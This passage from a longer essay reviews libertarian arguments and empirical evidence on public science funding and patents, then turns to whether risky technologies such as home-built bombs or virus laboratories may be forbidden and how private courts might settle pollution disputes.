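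Kealey's second argument is historical. Britain led the world economy in the nineteenth century with hardly any public support for science, while France and Germany spent heavily and failed to catch up. America then overtook Britain, also with little public funding. As late as 1940, private sources supplied $265 million of the $346 million America spent on research and development. The British and American governments later increased their funding enormously, yet growth in the leading economies stayed at about 2 per cent a year. Kealey thinks public money merely displaced private money, and he cites a 2003 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The report compared 21 economies between 1971 and 1998 and found that private research raised growth while public research did not.

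The history shows that a country can industrialise and produce scientists like Faraday and Darwin without a science ministry. But the argument from steady growth would also imply that private research is useless, which Kealey denies, because companies' own research spending has also multiplied since 1940 without speeding up growth. Growth would also stay steady if discoveries were becoming harder to make and researchers needed ever more money to make them at the same rate.

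The medical historian Victoria Harden replied to Kealey in Cato Unbound's *History Supports Government Funding for Public Health*, arguing that America had already tried relying on philanthropy. After the First World War, chemists wanted a privately funded institute for medical research, but existing institutes opposed a competitor, industry was reluctant to pay for basic work, and the professions quarrelled over who would run it. The institute's supporters eventually turned to Congress, which created the National Institute of Health in 1930.

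Harden's main example was AIDS. When doctors first recognised the disease in 1981, scientists had only just confirmed that retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs, infect humans. Much of what they knew came from government cancer research, and every retrovirologist who helped to identify HIV had trained or worked with colleagues at the government's laboratories in Bethesda, Maryland. AZT, the first drug with any effect against AIDS, also came from a public programme for screening cancer drugs. Harden admitted that private science might have done all this, but doubted that it would have been as quick. Kealey anticipates her argument in his essay, where he says that people can list what public money discovered but not the discoveries it displaced. He is right, so lists of successes can't settle the question for either side.

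The other two respondents focused on issues other than growth. Patrick Michaels, a climatologist, argued that scientists who depend on government grants come to share the government's agenda. David Guston, a political scientist, agreed with Kealey in rejecting the public-good argument but still defended public research, arguing that governments have to make rules and settle disputes about technology and will do it badly if they know less than the companies involved.

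### Who made the iPhone?

The economist Mariana Mazzucato goes much further than Arrow. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she argued that governments take the early risks that private investors avoid, as well as filling gaps left by the market. Her best-known example is the iPhone. Public money, much of it military, helped develop the internet, satellite positioning, touchscreens and the research behind the voice assistant Siri. Since taxpayers took the risk, she wants them to receive a share of the profits.

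The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey and the Italian writer Alberto Mingardi answered her in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020). They argue that funding a product's component technologies doesn't make the state its inventor. In their view, officials funded these technologies for their own purposes and did not foresee the smartphone, while entrepreneurs worked out what customers would want and risked their own money on it. The libertarian philosopher Tibor Machan had made a similar argument about the internet in *Some Skeptical Reflections on Research and Development*. He argued that the Defense Department acted more as a customer than as a designer, and that commercial investment produced most of the network's growth. He also pointed out that nobody knows what taxpayers would have done with the money.

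McCloskey and Mingardi are more convincing than Mazzucato about entrepreneurship, because Apple's success depended on judgments that no defence official was making. But their reply doesn't refute Arrow's argument that private investors would undervalue knowledge with wide and unpredictable benefits. Arrow never supposed that governments could foresee how people would use research, and if companies keep finding profitable uses for knowledge that a government paid for with something else in mind, that knowledge has the kind of benefits he described. Mazzucato's examples don't prove that the technologies would never have appeared without the state, and she needs to show something close to that to justify a public claim on the profits.

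### Measuring the returns

Economists test whether public research adds anything by looking for cases in which funding changed for reasons unrelated to the results. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, found such cases in the funding rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most public medical research in the United States. NIH committees score applications, and the agency ranks each application against others scored by the same committee. One proposal can therefore be funded while an equally good one is rejected, depending on which committee reads them and how much money is left for the disease in question. They compared areas of research that gained funding by chance in this way with areas that lost it, and traced links from NIH grants to later patents held by private companies.

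An extra $10 million of NIH money led to a net increase of 2.3 private patents. Basic and applied grants had about the same effect. Private patenting in those areas would not have risen if public money had simply displaced company research. The study can't establish whether the money was well spent, because some patents are worth billions and others nothing.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied how public research funding affects economic growth. They examined every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five American agencies, separating changes that reflected the state of the economy from those with other causes, such as alarm over Sputnik. They found that increases in nondefence research led in the long run to more innovation and higher business productivity. They estimated the return at 140 to 210 per cent, meaning that an extra dollar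 in the country's stock of public research would add $1.40 to $2.10 to output each year. From these estimates, they attributed a fifth of postwar growth in business productivity to government-funded research.

These returns are suspiciously high. The estimates depend on a few large budget changes whose effects took years to appear, and much else happened in those years. An earlier version of the study gave a range of 150 to 300 per cent, according to ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank that favours public research. But the true return could be far below either range and still be much higher than the return on most investments.

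In *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2026), Fieldhouse and Mertens found that the social returns to publicly funded research broadly match other economists' estimates for private research and for research as a whole. They also calculated that American productivity would be 0.2 to 0.4 per cent higher after seven years or more if Congress fully funded the research increases it authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

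These results are strong evidence against Kealey's claim that public research has no economic benefit. They are better evidence than the OECD comparison he relies on, because countries that spend more on public research differ in many other ways that affect growth. Public money may still displace private money in particular fields, but the NIH study suggests it can also encourage private work. Kealey's evidence that copying is slow and costly still holds, and it helps explain why companies do as much research as they do. Rothbard was right that research competes with other good uses of money, and probably right that a country should not entrust it all to a few large organisations. His argument about salaries works only against people who thought employers were short of engineers.

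Kealey does have a point in calling the economic benefit of military research trivial. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that defence research had no significant effect on productivity, perhaps because its results are slow to reach the public. This is awkward for Rothbard and Machan, who would keep military research and end public support for the rest. They can answer that an army exists to protect people's rights, not to raise productivity. Rothbard could also accept every figure above and still object that the money came from taxes. Libertarians who argue from consequences can't make that objection, and the figures give them a strong reason to oppose deep cuts to civilian science like those in Argentina under its libertarian president, Javier Milei.

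### The libertarian quarrel over patents

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to use an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years. Customers, rather than taxpayers, then pay for the research through higher prices. Arrow argued that this is wasteful because letting one more person use an existing invention costs almost nothing, and any price above that keeps some people from using it. A patent that rewards the inventor more also causes more of this waste.

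Libertarians disagree about whether patents protect property or violate it. Ayn Rand defended them. Her essay *Patents and Copyrights* calls them the legal form of "a man's right to the product of his mind". She argued that all property begins in thought, so an inventor has at least as good a claim as a farmer. She held that people can own inventions but not discoveries about nature, and that patents must expire because otherwise an inventor's descendants could live off other people's work forever.

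Stephan Kinsella, a patent lawyer, took the opposite view in *Against Intellectual Property* (2001). He argued that people need property rights because two people can't both use the same thing as they wish. If someone takes your bicycle, you can't ride it, but if someone copies your design for a bicycle, you still have the design. Ideas are not scarce in this sense, so nobody needs to own them. A patent also gives its holder some control over other people's belongings, which Kinsella considered a form of aggression. If I patent a new kind of chair, I can stop you from making one out of your own wood.

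Rothbard wanted to protect inventions through contracts rather than patents. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, he imagined an inventor named Brown who sells a better mousetrap on the condition that the buyer, Green, doesn't copy it. Green has bought every right in the mousetrap except the right to reproduce it, so he breaks the agreement if he sells copies. Rothbard rejected patents because they also stop people who arrive at the same invention independently and have taken nothing from anyone.

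In Rothbard's example, Brown sells Green a mousetrap on the condition that Green not copy it, and a third man, Black, sees the mousetrap and makes his own. Rothbard said that Black may not do so, because Green couldn't pass on a right he never had. Kinsella replied that Black has signed nothing and has only learned something by looking. Kinsella seems right unless Brown already owns the idea, and the contract was supposed to protect Brown without such ownership. But if Black is free to copy, contracts offer inventors little protection for anything that customers can take apart.

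Kinsella's argument depends on the view that property exists only to prevent conflict over scarce things. For someone who thinks property also exists to encourage people to make things, it matters whether patents do that. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argued in *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008) that they mostly don't. Their opening example is James Watt, whose patent on an improved steam engine lasted until 1800. While it was in force, Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year, and over the next thirty years it added more than 4,000 a year. They blamed the slower growth on Watt's use of the patent to block rivals. George Selgin, a free-market economist, and John Turner later disputed this account, arguing that other obstacles held back the more powerful high-pressure engines. Stronger evidence for Boldrin and Levine's view comes from the whole US economy,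 where the number of patents granted each year roughly quadrupled between 1983 and 2010 with no matching rise in productivity growth or in the share of national income spent on research.

### What happens without patents?

Nineteenth-century Europe offers a rough test, because a few countries had no patent laws. The economic historian Petra Moser used the catalogues of the world's fairs of 1851 and 1876 to count nearly 15,000 inventions, both patented and unpatented. Countries without patents, such as Switzerland, were inventive for their size, but their inventors concentrated on industries where secrecy protected inventions well, such as scientific instruments and food processing. After the Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, Dutch invention also shifted towards food processing. Even in Britain, which had patents, inventors had patented only about 11 per cent of their 1851 exhibits.

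Moser's evidence supports Boldrin and Levine's claim that invention can flourish without patents, but it also shows that patents influence what people invent. The evidence is imperfect, because Swiss inventors could still patent their work abroad and exhibitors at a fair show only what they are willing to reveal. A country without patents today might get plenty of new software and industrial processes but few new drugs, because a drug's formula is easy to copy once a company has paid for years of trials.

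Patents can also get in the way of later inventors. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, wrote that he had wrongly assumed in his 1959 article that nobody could patent the results of basic science. He traced part of the problem to an early twentieth-century American case that allowed a patent on purified adrenaline because adrenaline is never pure in nature. Patents on isolated genes followed similar reasoning. Nelson feared that the owner of a basic finding could keep out competing researchers, when progress depends on many people trying different approaches.

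The economist Heidi Williams (2013) used the human genome to study whether exclusive rights hold back later research. The company Celera sequenced many genes before the public Human Genome Project did, and required commercial users of its data to buy a licence. Its control over each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene, within about two years. Williams found that Celera's genes attracted 20 to 30 per cent less later research and product development than genes that had been public from the start. Celera relied largely on contracts and database rights rather than patents, so contracts, the form of protection Rothbard preferred, can also hold back research.

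Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019) studied actual gene patents and got a different result. Similar patent applications can succeed or fail depending on how strict the examiner is, which let them compare genes whose patents were granted with genes whose patents were refused. The two groups attracted about the same amount of later research. Nelson's fear therefore seems justified only in some circumstances. One possible explanation is that a patent obliges its owner to publish the invention, whereas Celera controlled access to the data.

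Medicine remains the hardest case for people who would abolish patents. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Williams (2015) found that companies run fewer trials of treatments for early-stage cancers, where it takes longer to show that a drug extends life, than for advanced cancers. Companies usually file for a patent before the trials begin, so a longer trial leaves fewer years of protection. The pattern may also reflect investors' impatience, but it suggests that drug companies favour research they can profit from before their patents expire. Boldrin and Levine recognised the problem and proposed, among other things, that the government pay for the later stages of drug trials. Many libertarians who dislike patents dislike such subsidies just as much.

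## When may a dangerous technology be forbidden?

Libertarians agree that people may use force to stop an attack. Dangerous technology is a harder case because it may do no harm for years, or ever. Someone who keeps a deadly virus in a freezer has not yet hurt anyone, and on a simple reading of the non-aggression principle, anyone who breaks in to destroy it is the aggressor. The case for forbidding such technology depends on whether putting other people at risk is itself a kind of aggression, and libertarians disagree about that.

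### Rothbard: wait for an overt act

Rothbard (1982) argued in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* that risk alone is not aggression and that the law should forbid only concrete, physical invasions of someone's body or property. In his view, people have a right to the physical integrity of what they own but not to its market value. If a rival brings out a Teflon-coated razor blade that prevents shaving cuts, the maker of the older blade loses money but has no claim, because nobody has touched his property.

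Rothbard allowed people to use force in self-defense before they are struck, but only if an attack is imminent and the attacker has begun it with an overt act. He imagined that Smith, who has an abnormal fear of frowns, shoots Jones for frowning at him from across the street. Smith is the aggressor even if his fear is sincere, but he could have fired lawfully if Jones had pulled out a gun and pointed it at him. Insults, vague threats about the future and "simple possession of a weapon" don't justify force.

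Rothbard held that people who act too early must pay for their mistake. In an American case from 1896, a storekeeper threatened by a rioting mob shot a plainclothes policeman who had come to help him. The trial court found for the policeman, but an appeals court reversed this because a reasonable man might have made the same mistake. Rothbard sided with the trial court because he favoured strict liability, a duty to pay for harm one causes even if one took reasonable care.

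He anticipated the complaint that waiting for an overt act is dangerous. He replied that the law can't reduce risk overall, only move it from one person to another. If people must wait until they are attacked before using force, you are in more danger from attackers but less from nervous people who might shoot you in supposed self-defence. He added that risk is subjective, so nobody can measure the total.

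This reply is reasonable for street fights, where the two dangers are similar. It fails when a man stores explosives under a block of flats, because moving them would be a small burden to him and make everyone upstairs much safer. Rothbard also expected people to pool their risks through insurance, and insurers could hardly set premiums if nobody could measure or compare risks.

Once harm has happened, Rothbard would make the victim prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant caused it. Courts normally reserve that standard for criminal trials and decide civil cases on the balance of the evidence. Rothbard thought that a 51 per cent case was barely better than chance, and that letting an aggressor go was far better than coercing an innocent person. He also would not accept statistics as proof. Higher rates of lung cancer among smokers were suggestive, he wrote, but many smokers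 never get the disease and many people who get it never smoked.

The result strongly favours polluters. When several factories pollute the same air, a sick neighbour has to show which of them made him ill. Rothbard quoted another writer who called this "almost always an impossible task" and replied that, if so, "we must assent uncomplainingly". He also held that only the individuals who commit a wrong should pay for it, so victims couldn't sue an employer for an employee's carelessness, even though a technician who leaves a valve open at a chemical plant will rarely have enough money to compensate a town.

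### The railway and the orchard

Rothbard was arguing partly against the British economist Ronald Coase, who in a 1960 article had treated harms like smoke as conflicts between two uses of the same resource. Rothbard explained Coase's reasoning with a railway whose smoke does $100,000 of damage to a farmer's orchard, and a device that would stop the smoke for $80,000. If the farmer has a right to be free of smoke, the railway will buy the device because it costs less than paying for the damage. If the railway has a right to emit smoke, the farmer will buy the device because it costs less than the damage he would otherwise suffer.

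Now suppose the device costs $120,000. A railway that is liable for the smoke will keep polluting and pay the farmer $100,000. If it isn't liable, the farmer will put up with the damage, because the device would cost him more. So the law determines who bears the cost, but the smoke stops only if the device costs less than the damage. Coase's conclusion assumes that bargaining costs nothing. Rothbard says that when bargaining is expensive, Coase and his fellow economist Harold Demsetz would assign the right in whichever way keeps that expense lowest.

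Rothbard objected that the farmer may love his orchard and want $1 million for its loss. If the law favors the farmer, he will get a court order against the smoke, and the railway won't pay him $1 million to lift the order. If the law favors the railway, Rothbard wrote, the farmer is unlikely to be able to raise $1 million to stop the smoke. The farmer would actually need only $120,000, the price of the device, but he may not have that much either. He would then have to live with smoke that a different law would have let him stop. So Rothbard was right that the law can affect what happens to the orchard as well as who pays.

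He was less convincing when he said that nobody can add up or compare costs because they exist only in people's minds. His own courts would have to put a price on the farmer's loss whenever they awarded damages.

Faced with a dangerous technology, Coase would ask what it costs to reduce the danger and who can do so most cheaply, whereas Rothbard would ask who invaded whose property. Coase's method works well for a railway and one farmer, who can bargain, but the owner of a plant that could poison a million people can't negotiate with each of them. Coase accepted that government regulation might sometimes do better when many people are involved, as they usually are with smoke.

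### The photon objection

Rothbard's rule, like self-ownership, has trouble with tiny intrusions such as specks of soot. In David Friedman's example, firing a thousand-megawatt laser at a neighbour's front door plainly violates the neighbour's rights. If the right to control one's land is absolute, turning the beam down to the brightness of a torch makes no difference, because the owner alone decides what may enter. Under the same rule, nobody may switch on a lamp, because anyone who can see it from his own land, even through a telescope, has proof that some of its photons have trespassed. The rule would also count the carbon dioxide in people's breath as a trespass.

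Friedman made the same argument about small probabilities. If someone plays Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver pointed at your head, you may knock the gun out of his hand. An absolute right would let you do the same if the gun had a million chambers. Under such a right, a private pilot whose plane can fly a thousand miles could not take off without permission from everyone within that distance of the airport, because the plane might drift off course and crash through somebody's roof.

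Zwolinski (2014), in *Libertarianism and Pollution*, extended the objection to all pollution. He argued that libertarians take property rights so seriously that they may have to treat pollution far more severely than most of us would accept. Nozick, Rothbard and Eric Mack all tried to avoid this conclusion and reach something like "live and let live", but Zwolinski found that none of them entirely succeeded.

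Rothbard tried to avoid this problem by narrowing the meaning of invasion. He counted smoke and smells as invasions in themselves because people can see or smell them. Radio waves and low-level radiation cross boundaries without anyone noticing, so he considered them lawful unless a victim proves harm. He also let people acquire a right to pollute by being there first. An airport surrounded by empty land homesteads the right to make its usual noise, and people who later build houses nearby can complain only if it gets louder.

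The economist Robert Murphy defended this solution in FEE's *Nanoaggressions* (2015). Arthur Firstenberg had sued his neighbour for more than $1 million over the radiation from her wireless router, dimmer switches and other devices. Murphy thought Rothbard's test would resolve the case. Even if a judge recognised an absolute right not to be hit by photons, Murphy argued, the neighbour could sue Firstenberg for the photons he was sending her. Builders and landlords could also prevent such disputes by putting rules about acceptable nuisances in their contracts.

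Contracts are a sensible way for neighbours to deal with routers, but Rothbard's test is a poor guide to danger. Under it, the smell of a barbecue counts as an invasion, while an odourless gas that causes cancer is lawful until a patient can prove beyond reasonable doubt that it caused his cancer. The test also doesn't resolve Friedman's lamp example, since the neighbours can see the lamp.

Friedman concluded that libertarians who forbid only "significant" invasions are judging rules by their consequences, even if they call it something else. If they say instead that people silently consent to each other's small invasions, supporters of taxation can claim silent consent too. The philosopher Michael Huemer drew a more moderate conclusion from the laser and lamp examples. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2014), he argues that the broad outline of property rights is natural but that conventions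 or laws must settle the details. How much risk people may impose on their neighbours seems to be one of those details.

### Nozick: forbid it, or allow it and pay?

Nozick took these problems more seriously than most libertarians. In his chapter on risk, he asked why the law should ever forbid an act if whoever does it fully compensates the victims, and why it shouldn't forbid every act that crosses someone's boundary without consent.

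Nozick's main reason for forbidding some acts was fear. If someone says he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you might think the money is enough for a broken arm and still spend the month afraid. In a society that allowed such assaults, everyone would be afraid, and nobody would compensate the people who worried but were never attacked. Nozick also thought it unfair to let people cross someone's boundary first and compensate them later, because compensation that leaves the victim exactly as well off as before gives the whole benefit of the exchange to the person who crossed the boundary.

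But a law that punished every crossing of another person's boundaries, including accidents, would make ordinary life very insecure. Getting permission in advance is often too expensive, and it may be impossible if nobody knows who the victim will be. Nozick would therefore allow some acts that people don't fear, as long as the victims are compensated. He applied similar reasoning to pollution, arguing that a noisy airport should continue only if its benefits to passengers exceed its costs to the neighbours, and that the people who benefit should actually pay the neighbours.

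Nozick could not find a principled way to decide how much risk is too much. The obvious method is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size and set a limit. A 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a $10,000 car then counts as a loss of $10. But natural-rights theorists hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so they can't easily say that a $10 risk is too small to matter. A limit of zero would forbid Friedman's pilot from flying, because every flight carries some risk.

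He considered three policies for a risky act: banning it, allowing it if the people it actually hurts are compensated, and allowing it if everyone it endangers is compensated. He thought that compensating everyone at risk would be fairer but enormously cumbersome. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of releasing a virus that would kill a million people, which is an average of 100 deaths a year. At $10 million per life, compensating everyone at risk would require the laboratory to pay $1 billion a year, or about 12 cents to every person on Earth. Compensating only the victims would be much simpler, but the laboratory would pay nothing in most years and owe $10 trillion after a leak, mostly for people who had died and could not receive it. Proposals to charge AI developers for risk before any harm occurs address the same difficulty.

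Small risks also add up. An activity that gives you a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year won't frighten you, but 10,000 such activities would give you about a 1 per cent chance. Banning them all would be needlessly harsh, because many could go on safely if the others stopped. Nozick saw that somebody would have to tax risky acts or decide which were valuable enough to keep, and that a society without a government has nobody with the authority to do this. He thought some unplanned process might solve the problem but couldn't say what it was.

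The legal scholar Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death, since everyone gains the freedom to do the same. Nozick found this less fair than direct payment, because a child killed by one of these risks has had no comparable benefit from imposing them. Fried's bargain makes good sense for driving, where most people who endanger others are also endangered by them, but less sense for a laboratory that a few people own and that could infect everybody else.

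Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky act may owe compensation to the person they stop. If they won't let someone with epilepsy drive, they should compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by helping with his taxi fares. But they owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers. Unlike Rothbard's rule, this principle lets people prevent a disaster before anyone has begun an attack.

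The philosopher David Sobel thinks these solutions weaken Nozick's principle of self-ownership. *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (Sobel 2012) imagines a pollutant whose only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year. If the strength of a right doesn't depend on how much harm a violation does, causing the itch is as hard to justify as taking someone's spare kidney, and much of the world's industry would have to close. Letting polluters pay compensation avoids this result. But Sobel argues that owning your body then means only that others must leave you no worse off, not that they need your permission to cross its boundaries.

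Sobel also found Nozick's limits on the policy unconvincing. If it is unfair for the person who crosses the boundary to keep all the benefit, that person could pay the victim more. This is a good reply about the division of benefits, but larger payments to victims would not help people who live in fear and never become victims.

Sobel built on *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, an essay by the philosopher Peter Railton, who objected to treating morality as a set of boundaries inside which people may do as they please. In a passage Sobel quotes, Railton wrote that because we live in, and are connected through, a shared environment, it is a mistake to think of "individuals as set apart by propertylike boundaries". Libertarians can fairly reply that such boundaries work well against burglars and murderers, and that a few hard cases don't make the easy ones doubtful. But air, water and infections cross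 boundaries all the time, so most cases of pollution and disease are hard ones.

In the MIT doctoral thesis *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz (1978) argued that Nozick was wrong to treat each risky act as something one person does to another, because everyone creates risks and everyone bears them, often from many people at once. Rabinowitz therefore wanted public rules for everyone in an area, judged by their overall results and made by people chosen democratically. This seems the most natural answer to the problem of small risks that add up. Rabinowitz acknowledged that a minimal state could adopt it and remain minimal. Anarcho-capitalists would have more trouble, since they would have to get such rules from private contracts and competing courts.

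### A bomb in the basement

Weapons of mass destruction are a severe test for all these views. Under the rule in Rothbard's 1982 article, a man who keeps an atom bomb in his basement without using it or threatening anyone has attacked nobody. Some libertarians accept this. The Voluntaryist's *From Slingshot to Nukes* holds that people may own any weapon they have justly acquired, including nuclear weapons. But Rothbard condemned nuclear weapons in *The Ethics of Liberty* because nobody can use them against the guilty alone.

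In *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, first published in 2000, the economist Walter Block and his co-author Matthew Block developed this idea into a general rule. Under this rule, a weapon is legitimate if its user can confine its force to aggressors. People may own a pistol or even a bazooka because they can aim it at an attacker. Nobody may own a hydrogen bomb on Earth, since setting one off there would always kill innocent people.

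Under this rule, the more crowded a place is, the less powerful its residents' weapons may be. If only 1,000 people lived on Jupiter, evenly spread, each could keep an atom bomb in the basement, because the blast and fallout would reach only an enemy or the owner's own land. If the whole Earth were as crowded as a packed phone booth, even a pistol might be unlawful. Block drew the boundary between lawful and unlawful weapons as a downward-sloping curve. He suggested that if we could measure weapon power and population density, their product would be constant along the curve, so doubling the density would halve the permitted power.

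Block then considered someone who wants a live hydrogen bomb purely as a work of art. He would let the owner display the casing but not keep the live bomb. If people's perceptions matter at all, he argued, the threatened neighbours' view should count and the owner's should not. He compared the neighbours to a man who shoots someone rushing at him with a knife and shouting "Kill!", then learns that the attacker was an actor rehearsing with a rubber knife. Block considered the shooting self-defence.

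Block was less sure what to do about disassembled bombs. A bomb whose trigger is a mile away can't explode by itself, but a determined person can soon bring the trigger back. If the law forbids people to keep the pieces near each other, it seems to be moving toward a ban on storing copper and zinc. Block admitted that there was "no real solution" and left the matter to the judgment of a reasonable man, a standard Rothbard had rejected as vague.

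In *Property Rights and Gun Control* (2021), Fegley and Dominiak replied that Block had overlooked property. A packed nightclub is as crowded as a phone booth, but its owner decides whether customers may bring knives, and people who dislike the rule can go elsewhere. They also denied that owning a bomb could violate anyone's rights, because only acts violate rights and possession is a status. Acquiring a bomb is an act, but they argued that acquiring one in secret threatens no one. It isn't an imminent attack either, so the neighbours have no right of self-defence.

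They drew a disturbing parallel with a man who has beaten his wife and will very probably do so again. He is not attacking her while he sleeps, so in their view she can't claim self-defence if she kills him then. They also thought that giving the neighbours' fears so much weight could justify forbidding more than bombs, since a neighbour they call Karen may be just as frightened of an AR-15 rifle as Block is of a bomb. They added that Block's example of the man with the pistol didn't support his case, because under strict liability someone who shoots a harmless actor has violated the actor's rights, however reasonable the mistake.

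Block (2023), in *Rejoinder to Fegley and Dominiak on Property Rights and Gun Control*, insisted that possessing a nuclear weapon in itself violates rights. He pointed out that thieves possess stolen goods and kidnappers possess their victims, and nobody thinks these people innocent. He considered a bomb in a city basement an obvious case of imminent danger, unlike Karen's rifle, because she can aim the rifle. He added that his Jupiter example had always involved property, since he had assumed that each settler would own a gigantic estate and keep the bomb in the middle of it.

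*Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control* (Fegley and Dominiak 2025) answers that the kidnapper commits his crime when he locks the victim up. If keeping the victim were a continuing act, it argues, a kidnapper who died a moment later would still be kidnapping two years after his death. It accuses Block of assuming that possession is a threat when he needed to prove it. It also applies Rothbard's airport example to Block's bomb. If a settler on an empty planet displays a bomb on his mantelpiece, the bomb remains lawful even if a city grows up around it, and people who later choose to live within range can't make him give it up.

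Fegley and Dominiak are closer to what Rothbard wrote about threats in 1982, but much of their argument about possession misses the issue, which is whether an act that puts a million people at risk violates those people's rights. Calling possession a status doesn't settle this, because building a bomb, arming it and putting it under a city are all acts. Fegley and Dominiak's rule also works much worse for bombs than for rifles. Neighbours may have time to stop a man who raises a rifle, but if they have to wait until he reaches for the trigger of a bomb, their right of self-defence is almost useless.

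Block has the better view of the danger, but he was wrong to appeal to the neighbours' fears. He didn't need to, because the damage a hydrogen bomb would do to a city is a physical fact that doesn't depend on how Karen or the owner feels.

### Dangerous without being a weapon

Block exempted nuclear power stations, aircraft and laboratory viruses from his rule because they aren't weapons. The rule would otherwise seem to cover them, since nobody can confine the damage from an explosion, a crash or an escaped virus to the guilty. Without the exemption, he wrote, we would have to ban every device whose worst possible accident could hurt outsiders, including baseball stadiums without roofs, since a home run can break somebody's window.

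Block was right to want an exemption for baseball, but this one is too broad. A virus that escapes from a vaccine laboratory spreads the same way as one that escapes from a weapons laboratory, and the researchers' good intentions don't reduce the harm. Block could have exempted stadiums and aircraft by applying his own curve to accidents. A plane crash usually kills hundreds of people at most, whereas an escaped virus could kill millions, so a rule based on destructive power could allow flying and still forbid some kinds of virus research. He would also have had to account for probability, which his theory of weapons leaves out.

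Fegley and Dominiak would leave such a laboratory to property owners and contracts. A landlord could refuse to rent to it, and a planned community or an insurer could make rules for its members. These arrangements might work well for a danger that stays local. But an infection can spread to people who never agreed to any of these contracts, and on their theory those people seem to have no grounds for complaint until it reaches them. Even then, if Rothbard's standard of proof applied, they would have to show beyond reasonable doubt that the virus came from this laboratory and not from nature or another laboratory.

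Another writer in Rothbard's tradition reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Mises Wire's *How Property Rights — Properly Understood — Limit the Spread of WMDs* replies to the philosopher Christopher Freiman, who imagined a scientist named Bobby building an atomic bomb in his garage. Freiman thought arguments from rights would let Bobby keep his bomb, so we should judge weapons laws by costs and benefits instead. The article answers that the bomb imposes a risk of accident on the neighbours, so Bobby must either build it far enough away that an accident would hurt nobody else or buy permission from everyone it might affect.

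This argument applies equally well to a virus laboratory, because it doesn't depend on what Bobby's device is for. If the worst leak could reach the whole world, the laboratory would need everyone's permission, which amounts to a ban. It also couldn't claim to have been there first, since billions of people were alive before it opened. But the same reasoning would stop Friedman's pilot from flying. The article avoids this conclusion by assuming that Bobby's bomb is very risky and that a gun stored at home is not, but it doesn't say how large a risk has to be before someone needs the neighbours' permission.

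Nozick's approach is more flexible. If the danger was great enough, it would let people close the laboratory before anything went wrong, though they might then owe its owners compensation for the disadvantage. If the danger was smaller, they could let the work continue and make the laboratory pay for any harm. But Nozick didn't say how great the danger must be to justify a ban, and someone would have to estimate the chance of a leak to apply his approach.

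## How would safety rules be made and enforced without a state?

If a factory or laboratory may endanger its neighbours only up to some limit, somebody has to set that limit and enforce it. Minarchists would leave this to the state's courts and police. Anarcho-capitalists need private firms to do it, and Friedman has given one of the most detailed accounts of how such firms might work. He offered it as one possibility among many, because he thought it foolish to predict confidently what entrepreneurs would come up with.

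### Law as a product

In Friedman's model, people hire a protection agency much as they now buy burglar alarms or insurance. The agency might install locks, patrol the streets or hunt down offenders, and it might compensate customers for losses it fails to prevent. Friedman expects each pair of agencies to agree in advance on a private court, or arbitrator, to settle disputes between their customers. Agencies that fought over these disputes instead would have to pay their staff more for the danger and raise their prices, so they would lose customers to more peaceful rivals.

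People have to agree on laws and judges in advance, because nobody who has just committed a crime will willingly accept a judge who might convict him. Beforehand, even a murderer wants to live under laws that forbid other people to murder him. This reasoning works well for murder and theft, which nearly everyone fears, but less well for pollution, because a chemical company knows in advance that it will answer pollution complaints far more often than it makes them.

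In this society, courts rather than a legislature make the law. Courts offer different rules, agencies choose the courts their customers prefer, and agencies whose customers disagree bargain with each other. Friedman uses capital punishment as an example. Suppose one agency's customers would pay a total of $20,000 a year for a court that executes murderers, and another's would pay $40,000 for a court that doesn't. The second agency pays the first agency $30,000 to accept a court without executions. It then raises its own charges by a total of $35,000, while the first agency cuts its charges by $25,000. Each agency makes $5,000, and each group of customers is better off than if the other group had got its preferred court without any payment between the agencies.

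Safety rules would come out of the same bargaining. People who live near chemical plants would want stricter rules than the owners would, and the side willing to pay more would usually win. Friedman expects the market to outlaw murder because staying alive is worth more to the victim than the killing is to the murderer. With pollution, the outcome could go either way, depending on what people can afford. If fumes would do $1 million of damage to residents who can raise only $300,000, and cleaning up would cost the owner $500,000, the residents may have to put up with the fumes. Friedman concedes that richer customers would get better law, but points out that they already do, and expects private agencies to serve the poor better than government police.

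Reason's *The God of the Machinery*, a review of the book's first edition, objected that this kind of bargaining rewards exaggeration. An agency with puritan customers could demand a ban on alcohol just to have something to give up in return for a ban on heroin. Similarly, a factory's agency could demand the right to dump far more waste than the factory produces, then charge the neighbours for a compromise. Rothbard would have called that demand illegitimate, but Friedman's model has no rule against making it. In *My Response to David Osterfeld*, Friedman accepts that neither anarchy nor a minimal state is sure to produce libertarian law, but he thinks anarchy comes closer.

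### A leak, from complaint to payment

Friedman used a stolen television to show how his system would work, and a dispute over a factory leak would follow much the same steps. Suppose solvent leaks from a factory's storage tank into Alice's well. She calls her protection agency, which tests the water, traces the solvent to the tank and asks the factory for $80,000 to cover a new water supply, her medical bills and the investigation. The factory replies that the solvent came from a dry cleaner up the road, and calls its own agency.

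The two agencies have a contract that names an arbitrator and the law the arbitrator will apply. If that law makes polluters strictly liable, Alice's agency has to show only that the solvent came from the factory. Otherwise, the agency may also have to show that the factory was careless. The standard of proof matters just as much, because if the agencies have adopted Rothbard's rule of proof beyond reasonable doubt, the dry cleaner may raise enough doubt to defeat her claim.

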